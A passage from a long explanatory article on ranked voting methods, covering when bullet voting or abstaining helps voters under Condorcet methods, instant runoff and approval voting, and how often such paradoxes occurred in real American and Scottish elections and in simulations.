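With six voters, the only cycle runs from A to B to D to C and back to A. Its smallest wins are A over B and D over C. Discarding both leaves B and C tied as the undefeated candidates. With seven voters, the three wins by a single vote are each the smallest in some cycle, and discarding them leaves only C undefeated. If a tie-break would have chosen B, the seventh voter's ballot has replaced their second choice, B, with their third choice, C. But the ballot didn't make their favourite, A, lose, and it didn't elect their last choice, D.

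Split Cycle always protects a favourite in this way. Suppose X is undefeated and a new voter ranks X first. Every rival's margin over X falls by one, and no other margin falls by more than one. If a rival's win over X was the smallest in some cycle, it either remains the smallest, so the method still discards it, or disappears. X therefore remains undefeated.

The reverse argument applies to last choices. Suppose Y defeats X and a new voter ranks X last. Y's margin over X grows by one, and no other margin grows by more than one. If Y's win wasn't already the smallest in a cycle, it therefore can't become the smallest, so X remains defeated.

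Minimax by margins satisfies both properties for similar reasons. Schulze's method and ranked pairs, two other well-known Condorcet methods, fail both once there are enough candidates for them to differ from minimax. Organisations that use Schulze's method are therefore not protected in every election.

Holliday and Pacuit don't consider the failure of full participation a serious flaw. A voter who ranks the candidates A, B, C, D adds a vote for A over B and a vote for C over D. In a cycle, those votes can reasonably eliminate B and save C, even though the voter prefers B to C. Ranking a candidate first or last is a clearer sign of support or opposition, and Holliday and Pacuit object when adding such a ballot makes the first-ranked candidate lose or the last-ranked candidate win. They consider that a flaw even if everyone votes sincerely and nobody considers abstaining.

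But their defence depends on margins, so it doesn't combine with the defence based on winning votes. Split Cycle elects A in the critics' 100-voter example, as minimax by margins does, so A's supporters gain by marking only A. Measuring defeats by winning votes would remove that gain, but it can violate positive involvement when ballots have blanks, as Woodall's 30-ballot example showed.

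## When a rational voter would withhold a second choice

A voter deciding whether to rank a second choice doesn't know how everyone else will vote. Withholding the second choice may elect their favourite if others vote one way and their last choice if others vote another way. The decision depends on how likely each result is and how much the voter likes the second choice.

### Weighing the gain against the risk

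Suppose a voter prefers A to B and B to C. Give a win for A the value 1, a win for C the value 0, and a win for B a value *u* somewhere in between. Let *p* be the chance that marking B second turns a win for C into a win for B, and *q* the chance that it turns a win for A into a win for B. The mark gains *u* in one case and loses 1 − *u* in the other, so the voter should leave B off when

*q*(1 − *u*) > *pu*.

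This is the same as *u* < *q*/(*p* + *q*). If the two chances are equal, the voter should leave B off when B is worth less than half as much as A. If *p* is three times *q*, the threshold falls to a quarter, and if *q* is three times *p*, it rises to three quarters. Both chances are tiny in a large election, but only their ratio matters as long as marking B is no burden to the voter.

With three candidates, *q* is zero under instant runoff, so withholding B never helps the voter. Under a Condorcet count, *q* can be positive, but only in some races. Under minimax by margins, marking B can make A lose the election only if B beats A one-on-one and A beats C by a larger margin than B beats A. A voter who expects A to lose to C, or to beat B, has no strategic reason to leave B off.

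A second-place mark for B may also make A win when C otherwise would. Suppose C beats A, A beats B, and B beats C by only a little. C wins because its defeat is the smallest. Extra second-place marks for B make that defeat bigger. Once it is no longer the smallest, A wins if C's lead over A is smaller than A's lead over B. If the voter's mark changes the winner from C to A with probability *r*, the voter should leave B off only when *q*(1 − *u*) > *pu* + *r*.

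Winning votes shrink *q* further. With three candidates, it is zero whenever more than half of all voters rank B above A.

A campaign can influence thousands of ballots at once, so its gamble is simpler than an individual voter's. In the 100-voter electorate used in earlier sections, A's 44 supporters can elect A under minimax by margins if they all mark only A. The plan relies on B's 20 supporters, all of whom prefer A to C. It would still work if some of them preferred C, as long as at least 13 ranked A second, but C would win if 11 or fewer did. In all these cases, B would win if A's supporters ranked B second.

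The campaign therefore gives up a certain win for B for a gamble between A and C. It should take that gamble only if the chance that A wins is greater than *u*. If A's supporters value B at 0.7, the campaign needs to be more than 70 percent sure how a rival's supporters will use their second choices.

Similar reasoning can justify a bullet vote under instant runoff once there are four candidates. In the 85-voter example from the section on instant runoff's paradoxes, A's six supporters rank B second, C third and D last. If they mark only A, C wins. If they rank everyone, B survives instead of C, and the winner is either B or D, depending on how C's supporters divide. Let C be worth *v* to the six, and let *s* be the chance that D would beat B. They should mark only A when

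*v* > (1 − *s*)*u*.

If B is worth 0.8 and C is worth 0.6, a 25 percent chance that B loses to D makes the two ballots equally good. The six don't need to be confident that B would lose, because C is nearly as good for them and would certainly win. But they have to know that their ballots will decide whether B or C is eliminated, which is much harder to predict.

### The cost of one more name

Ranking another candidate takes effort, mostly to learn enough about the remaining candidates to compare them. If *c* is that effort, measured on the same scale as the election result, the voter should mark B only when *pu* − *q*(1 − *u*) is greater than *c*. The sizes of the chances *p* and *q* now matter as well as their ratio.

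Under instant runoff with three candidates, *p* is the chance that A is eliminated first multiplied by the chance that one more ballot for B would then change the result. Suppose the latter is 1 in 5,000, and a voter would pay $10,000 to have A win instead of C and $6,000 to have B win instead of C. Marking B second is worth about $1.08 if A has a 90 percent chance of being eliminated first, but about a cent if A is a front-runner with a 1 percent chance.

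In an instant-runoff election, a supporter of the front-runner, A, may reasonably decide not to spend an evening reading about B and C, although marking a second choice they already have takes only a few seconds. Under a Condorcet count, A's lead on first choices doesn't justify the same decision. The supporter would need to expect A to beat both rivals one-on-one before concluding that a second choice won't matter.

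Some researchers include voters' effort in their models without assigning it a numerical value. In simulations for *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020), certain instant-runoff voters cast a bullet vote if they find that no option would stay in the count longer if they ranked it first than if they left their ballot blank. In *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020) assume that ranking a large field takes voters too much effort. They propose asking everyone for the same small number of top choices and measuring how often these shorter ballots pick the same winner as full ballots.

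McCune and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of very little work that included short ballots in models of voters' preferences. Their models combine short ballots with preferences that only roughly fit a left-right line. In these models, instant-runoff and Condorcet winners were much more similar in their average distance from the middle voter than an earlier study had found.

A campaign may also try to get voters to rank more candidates. *Campaigns for Lazy Voters* (Baumeister, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2012) examines whether a campaign can elect its candidate this way within its budget. It assumes that voters list the candidates they know they like and are indifferent among the rest. The campaign can persuade them to add names below those already on the ballot, at a cost that depends on the voter and the number of names. These costs are the campaign's, so the model doesn't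 explain why voters are reluctant to rank more candidates.

If persuasion is free, the best plan is obvious for some methods, such as a Borda count that gives unranked candidates no points. The campaign should ask everyone who left its candidate off the ballot to rank that candidate right after the ones they already listed. Baumeister and colleagues say this version of Borda is the most common in practice.

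A limited budget makes it harder for a campaign to choose which voters to target. In a Condorcet-style count, adding a candidate to a ballot helps that candidate only against those the ballot still leaves off. The campaign therefore has to find an affordable set of ballots that together add enough support in every head-to-head contest where its candidate is weak.

A campaign's task is simpler under instant runoff, because adding a candidate's name at the end of a ballot can only help that candidate. In Alaska's August 2022 election, Palin's campaign could have won by persuading 5,222 of the voters who ranked only Begich, about 46 percent of them, to rank her second, provided the rest still ranked no one else.

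### Two allies and a common opponent

The discussion so far has treated other voters' ballots as fixed. But if a bullet vote would help one candidate's supporters, a rival's supporters may be considering the same tactic, for example when candidates A and B appeal to the same majority.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | A | B | C |
| 28 | B | A | C |
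| 40 | C | – | – |

If everyone in the majority ranks both allies, A beats B by 32 to 28 and C by 60 to 40, so any Condorcet method elects A. If B's supporters mark only B, A loses to C by 40 to 32. This creates a cycle, and B wins because it has the smallest defeat, whether measured by margins or by winning votes. If both groups mark only their favourite, C beats A by 40 to 32 and B by 40 to 28, and the majority loses to its common opponent.

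Let each group value its ally at *u*. The payoffs below give A's group first and B's group second.

| | B's group ranks A second | B's group marks only B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's group ranks B second | A wins: 1, *u* | B wins: *u*, 1 |
| A's group marks only A | A wins: 1, *u* | C wins: 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither group can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Mutual support isn't one, because B's group can do better by dropping A. There are two equilibria in which each group makes a definite choice. In both, one group marks only its own candidate, the other group ranks that candidate anyway, and that candidate wins.

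The two groups are in different positions, though. A's group never gets a better result by marking only A, since A wins anyway if B's group cooperates, and marking only A elects C if it doesn't. Its bullet vote is useful only as a threat. B's group should cooperate if it thinks the chance that A's group will carry out the threat is above 1 − *u*. If B's supporters value A at 0.7, any chance above 30 percent is enough. But if B's group has already made a public and irreversible decision to mark only B, carrying out the threat would elect C.

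Either campaign also works only if enough supporters go along with it. If defeats are measured by margins, 25 of B's 28 supporters have to leave A off their ballots for B to win. If defeats are measured by winning votes, 21 are enough, so the measure that made bullet voting harder in the previous section makes it easier here. This is because C's 40 supporters left their second choices blank, so A's win over B has only 32 votes behind it.

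More generally, suppose A's group has *a* members, B's has *b* and C's has *c*, with *a* larger than *b* and C's supporters ranking nobody else. By margins, a united bullet vote by B's group elects B when

2*a* − *b* < *c* < 2*b*.

By winning votes, it works whenever

*a* < *c* < *a* + *b*,

which is always a wider range. In the example, C's group could have anywhere from 37 to 55 members under margins and from 33 to 59 under winning votes.

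The advantage of winning votes returns if C's supporters mark second choices. Suppose 20 of them rank A second and 20 rank B second, so that A beats B by 52 to 48. Under margins, B's group can still elect B by withholding its second choices, because A loses to C by 8 votes and B loses to A by only 4. Under winning votes, A still wins, because A's defeat has 40 votes against A and B's has 52 against B. So the safety of marking a second choice depends partly on whether a group's opponents mark theirs.

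Instant runoff removes the temptation to withhold a second choice in the original example. B has the fewest first choices and is eliminated first. If B's supporters have ranked A second, A beats C by 60 to 40. If they have marked only B, C beats A by 40 to 32, and they get a result worth nothing to them instead of one worth *u*. A's supporters don't need to threaten to withhold their second choices, which don't affect the result because A reaches the final round either way.

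### The Burr dilemma

Nagel (2007), in *The Burr dilemma in approval voting*, describes a similar conflict under approval voting, where a mark for an ally counts as much as a mark for the favourite. The name comes from the American presidential election of 1800, when each member of the Electoral College cast two equal votes and the running mates Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr tied.

Under approval voting, two allied candidates get the most votes if all their shared supporters mark both, but they then tie if neither gets votes from anyone else. Each therefore has a reason to ask some supporters to vote for them alone. If both succeed, they may lose to a candidate most voters oppose. Nagel warns of a "retaliatory spiral" in which approval voting turns back into ordinary single-choice voting.

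In the example above, if A's and B's groups each approve both candidates, A and B get 60 votes each and C gets 40. If only one group approves both, the other group's candidate wins. If neither does, C wins with 40. This is a game of Chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both do worst if neither does. Unlike in the Condorcet version, A's group now also gains from bullet voting when B's group approves both, because the alternative is a tie.

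Suppose a coin toss breaks the tie and neither group knows what the other will do. The symmetric equilibrium has each group marking only its favourite with probability

(1 − *u*)/(1 + *u*).

If each values its ally half as much as its favourite, this probability is a third, and C wins one time in nine. If each values its ally only a fifth as much, the probability is two thirds, and C wins four times in nine. C is therefore more likely to win when the allies value each other less.

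Smith and Smith, who favour range voting, accept that Nagel has a valid point but dispute his historical example. Jefferson and Burr won the two highest offices, so no spiral cost them the election. Smith and Smith think Portugal's 1986 presidential election would have been a more plausible example if it had used approval voting. They also argue that under range voting, supporters could give their favourite 99 points and the ally 97 to show a preference without harming the ally much.

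That makes the first step smaller, but voters still have a reason to take it. If both groups in the example score their candidates this way and give C no points, A beats B by 5,884 points to 5,876. B's group could then win by giving A 96 instead of 97, and A's group could respond by lowering its score for B.

Smith and Smith make a stronger objection to Nagel's suggestion that researchers look more closely at instant runoff. Under that system, voters may do better by ranking a compromise candidate above their favourite, as some of Palin's supporters could have done, and they say Nagel ignores this. Instant runoff solves the allies' problem here, but only by eliminating the weaker ally before that candidate's appeal to the other group can count.

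Adding rounds to an approval ballot doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *The effect of approval balloting on strategic voting under alternative decision rules*, Merrill and Nagel (1987) found that some features of multistage counts encourage voters to cast ballots that aren't purely sincere.

### How hard the strategy is to work out

Computer scientists study whether a group of voters who know everyone else's ballots could find a way to elect their candidate. For some voting methods this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known procedure solves every case quickly as elections grow. Letting voters rank only some of the candidates can change both what the group can achieve and how hard it is to find a strategy that works.

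Narodytska and Walsh proved in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (2014) that short ballots give such a group no extra power under instant runoff. Suppose the group can elect candidate X with short ballots. It can add X to the end of every ballot that omits X, then fill in the remaining names in any order. The added names have no effect on a ballot until all its original names have been eliminated, and from then on they can only help X.

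The complete ballots may have to be insincere, though. In the 85-voter example, A's six supporters can elect C with complete ballots only by misstating their preferences.

Copeland's method behaves differently. It is a Condorcet method that scores candidates by the contests they win minus those they lose. In one of Narodytska and Walsh's examples, three people have voted and a fourth wants candidate P to win.

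| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C | P |
| 2 | B | C | A | P |
| 3 | P | C | A | B |

If the fourth voter marks only P, P ties with each of the others, who form a cycle among themselves. All four candidates then score zero, and P wins if the tie-break favors P. If the voter has to rank everyone, the extra rankings break the cycle, and no complete ballot elects P. The ballot P, A, B, C, for instance, gives A a score of 1, so A wins.

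A bullet vote is even more useful under the method that Menon and Larson call maximin in *Computational Aspects of Strategic Behaviour in Elections with Top-Truncated Ballots*. Each candidate's score is the smallest number of voters who prefer them to any one rival, and the highest score wins. Menon and Larson proved that a group trying to elect P can do no better than to mark P alone. Moving P to the top of a ballot never lowers P's score, and removing everyone below P doesn't change P's score and cannot raise any other candidate's.

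This method gives the same winner as minimax when all ballots are full, but it may not elect the Condorcet winner when some rankings are left blank. In the allies' example, before anyone truncates, A scores 32, B scores 28 and C scores 40, so C wins despite losing to both A and B by 60 to 40. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a bullet vote is always the best strategy under minimax by margins or by winning votes.

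In the 100-voter electorate, 21 of A's supporters can elect A under maximin by marking only A, compared with 41 under minimax by margins. Leaving the second choice blank lowers B's maximin score as much as falsely ranking C above B would.

Requiring complete ballots can make the group's calculation harder. The table gives results for groups whose members' votes carry different weights, as shareholders' votes do.

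| Method | Complete ballots required | Short ballots allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instant runoff | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Copeland | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Borda, no points for blanks | NP-hard | Quick |
| Borda, blanks share the remaining points | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Maximin | NP-hard | Quick |

For the two quick cases, the answer is to bullet vote. People seem to have found the Borda strategy without a computer. According to Narodytska and Walsh, one reason given for why the French Academy dropped the Borda count was that members had learned to rank fewer candidates.

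NP-hardness offers little protection against manipulation in an ordinary three-candidate election. It describes the worst cases, and Narodytska and Walsh warn that manipulation may often be easy on average. When every vote has the same weight, anyone with the ballot totals can test the relevant strategies with a few subtractions, but accurate totals are hard to get before the election.

Menon and Larson also found that, under a broad class of methods that includes Copeland and maximin, if a group of voters can defeat a candidate with short ballots, it can also defeat that candidate with complete ones. To do so, the group gives first place to the candidate who would have won with the short ballots and last place to the candidate it opposes. Leaving names off may still help the group choose the winner.

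### What people do in laboratories

In an experiment, researchers can pay voters according to who wins, so they know how much each result is worth to each voter. Most of the evidence closest to the model above comes from approval voting, where voters can always mark just one candidate.

In a 1996 study, Myerson, Weber and their colleagues ran three-candidate elections under plurality, approval voting and the Borda count, with and without opinion polls beforehand. A candidate who would lose every one-on-one contest occasionally won under each method, even after a poll. Close three-way races were common under approval voting and Borda. Voters who could support two allied candidates didn't always do so well enough to defeat a common opponent.

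*Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* (2019) included a candidate who would earn the participant only one cent, so *u* in the model was close to zero. When that candidate was leading, only 14.7 percent of participants approved every candidate with a positive payoff, including the one-cent candidate, in elections with one winner. The share was 11.3 percent with two winners and 8 percent with three.

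Not marking the one-cent candidate made sense when that candidate was leading, since the mark could have kept the participant from getting a better result. But people generally didn't mark the one-cent candidate when someone else was leading, either. In that version, 77.8 percent simply marked some number of their best candidates. They may have been following a rule such as "mark the ones worth having" without estimating how likely each mark was to change the result.

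People find the calculation difficult even when they know exactly how everyone else will vote. In *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, Dellis and Kröger (2024) had each participant vote alongside three computerised voters, whose ballots the participant saw in advance. Participants first had to pass a test on the rules. They then voted under both instant runoff and Borda, with either three or four candidates, and faced each set of computerised ballots twice in a row so that they could learn from the result.

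Participants chose the best available ballot less often under instant runoff than under Borda and didn't earn more with experience. Few of their instant-runoff ballots were sincere. Under instant runoff, the harder method, they more often made the mistake of swapping their first and second choices when this didn't help. On average, they would have earned more under instant runoff if they had submitted the ballots they used for Borda.

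The experiment didn't test bullet voting, because participants had to rank every candidate. But in one of its four-candidate elections, the best strategy under instant runoff was to rank one's second choice first, and the order of the other three candidates didn't affect the payoff. If the rules had allowed it, a participant who had worked that out could have ranked only that one candidate without losing anything.

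## How often missing rankings or missing voters change the result

If the ballot voters would have cast anyway is nearly always the best one, it matters little that the best ballot is hard to work out. How often their usual ballot falls short depends on what one counts. In roughly one American instant-runoff race in 180, some group could have got a better result by ranking fewer candidates or staying home. In roughly one in 35, the winner would have changed if voters had filled in more of their ballots. In roughly one in two, the winner had a majority of all the ballots cast, including the exhausted ones. Using one of these figures to support a claim about another can produce an error of nearly a hundredfold.

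### One case in 182 elections

Graham-Squire and McCune wrote a program to search the ballots of 182 American instant-runoff elections from 2004 to 2022. They found only one election, the Alaska special election of August 2022, in which a group of voters could have done better by ranking fewer candidates or not voting. That rate of 0.5 percent overstates how common the problem is, because the sample leaves out every race in which a candidate had a majority of first choices. Nobody can gain by staying home in such a race, since the winner's share only grows when people who prefer someone else don't vote. Graham-Squire and McCune think there were easily 100 of these races, which would lower the rate to about one in 280.

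However, the program can miss cases. It alters ballots in ways that seem likely to reveal one and recounts them, because nobody knows a test that finds every case in elections with more than three candidates or with incomplete rankings.

There were few cases to find in races with only three serious candidates, as a short argument shows. Suppose W beat B and X, but B would have won if some voters who prefer B to W had stayed home.

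1. While all three candidates remain, none of these voters' ballots counts for W. Their absence leaves W's total unchanged, so W still can't come last.
2. If X went out first in the original count, W beat B in the final round. Removing voters who prefer B can't reverse that.
3. So B went out first. To win now, B has to overtake X and then beat W without the absent voters' help, which means that B already led W one-on-one.

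Voters can therefore gain by staying home only if the winner would have lost one-on-one to the candidate who came third. Only three of the 182 elections had a winner who would have lost one-on-one to any other candidate. The Condorcet winner lost in two of them, in Alaska and in Burlington, Vermont, and the third, in Minneapolis, had a cycle.

Under the rule from the Alaska example, staying home can work only if a row's first lead is smaller than its second. The leads below come from adding up the ballots.

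| Election | Favourite's lead over second choice | Second choice's lead over winner | Could staying home work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | Wright over Montroll, 743 | Montroll over Kiss, 590 | No |
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | Arab over Gordon, 436 | Gordon over Worlobah, 73 | No |
| Alaska US House, August 2022 | Palin over Begich, 5,164 | Begich over Peltola, 8,442 | Yes |

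In Burlington's 2009 mayoral election, Wright supporters who preferred Montroll to Kiss could not quite have elected Montroll by staying home. He would have reached the final round only if 744 of them had abstained, but he could have lost only 589 of their votes and still beaten Kiss there.

Compromising would have worked more often, in seven of the 182 elections (3.8 percent), according to Graham-Squire and McCune. The extra first-choice votes for the compromise candidate may eliminate the candidate who would otherwise have won.

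In Pierce County, Washington, McCarthy beat Bunney in the final round of the 2008 race for county executive, after Goings was eliminated. Bunney's supporters couldn't have helped Goings by not voting, because McCarthy beat Goings one-on-one. But if about 15,000 of the Bunney supporters who preferred Goings to McCarthy had ranked Goings first, McCarthy would have been eliminated instead, and Goings would have beaten Bunney. If more than about 26,500 had done so, Bunney would have been eliminated and McCarthy would still have won.

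Staying home almost never helps the people who do it, and it often makes their candidate lose. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) calculates how many extra ballots would have changed the winner in recent ranked-choice contests. Fewer than 5 percent of the votes cast would have been enough in seven of 54 Democratic primary contests in New York City in 2021 and in 11 of 52 Alaskan contests in 2024. In all 18, the way to change the result with the fewest extra ballots was to add voters who ranked the losing candidate first.

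### Scottish councils

Scotland supplies many more ballots, though most come from elections that fill several seats by the single transferable vote. McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, examined 1,079 local elections, of which only 30 filled a single seat. They looked for the no-show paradox and for candidates who would have lost with more support, won with less support, or lost a seat if there had been more seats. They found at least one of these anomalies in 62 elections.

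The no-show paradox appeared in 39 elections, or 3.6 percent, but only one of these was for a single seat. The paradox has more ways to occur in an election for several seats, because a change in the order of elimination can affect any of them. One of the 39 was the 2012 election in Steòrnabhagh a Tuath, a ward in the Outer Hebrides. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland*, report that gaining support could also have hurt a candidate there, and losing support could have helped one.

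One case in 30 single-seat elections is too few to give a reliable rate. An earlier study that McCune and Graham-Squire cite found no cases in 135 instant-runoff elections, nearly all in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Why simulations give much higher rates

In June 2026, Mohsin published a very different result for simulated electorates whose preferences fit a left-right line. Each rate below is the percentage of 100-voter instant-runoff elections in which some group could have gained by not voting.

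| How the simulation draws voters | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each candidate is equally likely to be a voter's favourite | 30.8 | 67.6 | 97.0 |
| Voters spread evenly along the line, with candidates evenly spaced | 31.7 | 70.8 | 97.9 |
| Each ranking that fits the line is equally likely | 0 | 11.4 | 45.0 |
| Voters, not candidates, stand in order, and each pair of candidates switches places once along the row | 0 | 5.9 | 20.3 |

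With three candidates, the argument about W, B and X accounts for nearly all of the difference. Staying home can help voters only if the candidate who comes last would have beaten the winner. When the candidates are on a line, only the centre candidate can be in that position. Under the first two methods, each candidate gets about a third of the first choices, so the centre candidate comes last about a third of the time. That candidate would usually beat either rival by a wide margin, so a few absent voters are enough to change the result.

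Under the third method, only four rankings are possible with three candidates on a line, and two of them put the centre candidate first. If each ranking is equally likely, the centre candidate gets about half the first choices and almost never comes last. Under the fourth method, the centre candidate either gets about half the first choices or is too weak to beat the winner.

For three candidates, the simulated rate mostly reflects how often the centrist candidate is eliminated first. In the American data, that happened in very few races. Rates from other simulations differ for similar reasons. McCune and Graham-Squire cite one study of three-candidate elections, based on a spatial model, that estimated the rate of the no-show paradox at between 0.38 and 0.47 percent. Another, which drew rankings at random without any political structure, estimated it at between 4.1 and 5.6 percent. The rate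 in the American data is close to the lower range.

With four or more candidates, some voters can get a result they prefer by staying home, even when instant runoff elects the Condorcet winner. Suppose A, B, C and D are ordered from left to right on the political spectrum, and 100 voters rank them as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | A | B | C | D |
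| 6 | B | A | C | D |
| 14 | B | C | A | D |
| 15 | C | B | D | A |
| 10 | C | D | B | A |
| 31 | D | C | B | A |

C beats every other candidate one-on-one and also wins the instant-runoff count. But if ten of A's supporters stay home, B wins.

| Round | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone votes, first round | 24 | 20 | 25 | 31 |
| Second round | 30 | – | 39 | 31 |
| Final round | – | – | 69 | 31 |
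| Ten A voters stay home, first round | 14 | 20 | 25 | 31 |
| Second round | – | 34 | 25 | 31 |
| Final round | – | 49 | – | 41 |

When everyone votes, B is eliminated first, most of B's ballots go to C, and C wins. When the ten A supporters stay home, A is eliminated first, the remaining A ballots all go to B, and B beats C. The absent voters get their second choice instead of their third. The same thing happens if any number of A's supporters from five to 17 stay home. In Mohsin's simulations, too, voters at the ends of the line caused most of the cases under the first method.

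Adding candidates creates more chances for this kind of squeeze only if the added candidates have real support. In the simulated elections with ten candidates, the first two methods give each candidate about a tenth of the first choices. In real elections, a long ballot usually includes several candidates who are eliminated early without affecting the rest of the count. McCune and colleagues say they know of no real single-seat instant-runoff election with five or more viable candidates, so the 97 percent figure may describe a kind of contest that has never taken place.

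Mohsin's rates also include opportunities that real voters might not have recognised. The program knows every ballot and can choose any group of voters to stay home, as long as they all prefer the new winner. The searches of real ballots work the same way, so this doesn't explain why the simulated rates are higher. But it does mean that none of these rates should be read as the chance that a campaign could carry out the strategy.

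Mohsin also ran a test that requires voters to know less. It used five evenly spaced candidates and removed one, two or three voters with the same ranking, without first checking whether their absence would help them. When three voters whose favourite was second from the left and whose second choice was furthest left stayed home, they got a better result in 14.1 percent of elections and a worse one in 1.2 percent. Three voters at the far left got a better result in 6.8 percent and a worse one in 10.2 percent. Knowing where the candidates stand can therefore give some voters a reason to stay home, though not always the voters at the extremes, but three ballots would almost never change the result of a city election.

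### The same tests under a Condorcet method

As earlier sections showed, abstaining never gets voters a better result under a Condorcet method when voters fit a left-right line, or under minimax by margins when there are three candidates. Mohsin notes that previous simulations of left-right electorates found no cases where abstaining helped under three Condorcet methods.

For other electorates with four or more candidates, the theorem that Brandt and colleagues sharpened shows that abstention can pay, but not how often.

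Truncation is the greater worry under a Condorcet count. Graham-Squire and McCune publish full tables of the ballots among the last three candidates for four of the American elections that had a Condorcet winner. These tables make it possible to check whether any candidate's supporters could have elected their candidate by bullet voting under minimax by margins.

For that to happen, their candidate must beat a third candidate by more than the Condorcet winner beats their candidate. In each of the four elections, only one losing candidate beat another.

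| Election | Condorcet winner's lead over the rival | Rival's lead over the third candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | McCarthy over Goings, 14,495 | Goings over Bunney, 5,909 |
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | Montroll over Kiss, 590 | Kiss over Wright, 250 |
| San Francisco District 7, 2020 | Melgar over Engardio, 2,191 | Engardio over Nguyen, 1,606 |
| Alaska US House, August 2022 | Begich over Peltola, 8,442 | Peltola over Palin, 5,221 |

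Bullet voting could have worked only if the second number were larger than the first, and it is smaller in all four cases. Bullet voting could also have backfired. If 1,180 of the 2,043 Burlington voters who ranked Kiss, Montroll and Wright in that order had marked only Kiss, minimax by margins would have elected Wright, their last choice.

Four elections can't establish a rate, and these four aren't a random sample, since Graham-Squire and McCune published the ballots because something odd happened under instant runoff. As in Alaska, voters might also have filled in their ballots differently under a Condorcet count. Still, one would expect truncation to help the voters who use it in close and unusual races, and it wouldn't have helped them in these four.

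### Cutting every ballot short

Dickerson and colleagues tested how much lower rankings matter by erasing everything below a certain rank and recounting the ballots in 1,171 elections from the United States, Scotland and the American Psychological Association. They included only elections in which nobody had a first-round majority and voters were free to rank everyone. Each row leaves out elections with too few candidates for the cut to make a difference.

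| Rankings kept | Elections | Same instant-runoff winner as with full ballots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,171 | 76.1% |
| 2 | 1,139 | 89.7% |
| 3 | 1,073 | 96.8% |
| 4 | 926 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 708 | 99.7% |

Dickerson and colleagues conclude from this that a limit of three or more rankings rarely changes the winner. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, in *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting*, ran the same kind of test on 168 elections and stress that shorter ballots could have changed the outcome in a quarter of them.

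The two studies have almost the same results, although they sound as if they disagree. In the larger collection, too, 26 percent of elections had more than one possible winner as the number of rankings kept on each ballot varied. Most of these changes happen when ballots keep only one ranking, which turns instant runoff into plurality voting. The 26 percent figure therefore mainly measures how often instant runoff and plurality elect different people.

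The figures for two and three rankings probably overstate the effect on single-seat races. Most of the 1,171 elections were Scottish contests for several seats, which Dickerson and colleagues recounted as if there were only one. They note that such contests tend to be very close when counted this way. Of the 132 elections that actually filled one seat, only three changed winner when ballots were cut to two or more rankings. In one of these, a 2021 Republican primary for a New York City council seat, Mario Kepi wins if ballots keep one or two rankings, and David Carr wins if they keep three or four.

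In theory, ballot length could matter much more. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that an election with *k* candidates can have up to *k* − 1 different winners depending on how many rankings the ballot allows. With four candidates, 24 voters are enough to produce three different winners.

They also prove that with five or more candidates the maximum is impossible if voters' preferences fit a line. The first candidate eliminated then has at most two neighbours who can receive their ballots, too few to upset the whole order. In real elections, neither study found more than three winners. Tomlinson and colleagues found three in one of 168 elections, and Dickerson and colleagues in 14 of 1,171.

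A longer ballot doesn't always bring the result closer to the one that full ballots would give. When a 2012 North Ayrshire council election with 11 candidates is recounted for one seat, John Ferguson wins at every ballot length except nine rankings, where Joe Cullinane wins.

These tests are good evidence about limits on rankings but weaker evidence about bullet voting. They shorten everyone's ballot at the same point, so the effects on different candidates may partly cancel out. When a campaign asks its own supporters to mark one name, the missing rankings all come from one side. The tests also assume that voters wouldn't change the names they list if they had fewer spaces, and they can't recover the preferences of people who originally marked only one candidate.

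### When exhausted ballots could have decided the race

Exhausted ballots often leave the winner of the final round without a majority of all the votes cast. This happened in 95 of the 182 American elections that Graham-Squire and McCune examined. It happened in 57 of the 72 elections where a legal limit on rankings kept voters from ranking every candidate, and in 38 of the 110 where voters could rank them all.

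| | Voters couldn't rank everyone | Voters could rank everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elections | 72 | 110 |
| Winner short of a majority of all ballots | 57 (79%) | 38 (35%) |
| Average share of those winners | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Lowest share | 24.3% | 42.2% |

The lowest share was in San Francisco's District 10 in 2010, where fewer than a quarter of all voters had ballots that counted for the winner in the final round. Elections that limit rankings clearly have a higher rate, but a limit applies only when many candidates run, and a crowded field can itself cause more ballots to exhaust. Blanks that voters leave by choice also matter, as the 38 elections in the right-hand column show.

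A shortfall of this kind tells us whether exhausted ballots could have changed the winner, but not whether they would have. Let the winner have *w* votes in the final round and the runner-up *l*, and let *e* be the number of exhausted ballots. The winner has less than half of all the votes when

*w* < (*w* + *l* + *e*)/2,

which is the same as *w* − *l* < *e*. In other words, more ballots had exhausted than separated the two finalists. If all those voters had ranked the runner-up above the winner, the runner-up would have won.

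They would rarely all have agreed, of course. To win, the runner-up needs more than this share of the exhausted ballots:

1/2 + (*w* − *l*)/(2*e*).

The runner-up would need barely over half of the exhausted ballots to change the result when the final margin is tiny compared with the number of those ballots, and nearly all of them when the margin is almost as large as that number.

*Simpler Than You Think* estimates how often the runner-up would have reached the required share in the 106 single-seat contests in New York and Alaska and four multi-seat contests in Portland, Oregon. In New York, 27 of the 54 runners-up and four third-place candidates could have won if enough exhausted ballots had favored them. In Alaska, four of the 52 runners-up could have won this way.

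The study then estimated the missing preferences in several ways. One method divided exhausted ballots between the finalists in the same proportion as other ballots overall. Another used the proportion among ballots with the same first choice. The winner would probably have changed in three of the 110 contests: New York's 2021 Democratic primaries for mayor and Queens borough president, and the 2024 race for Alaska's House District 28.

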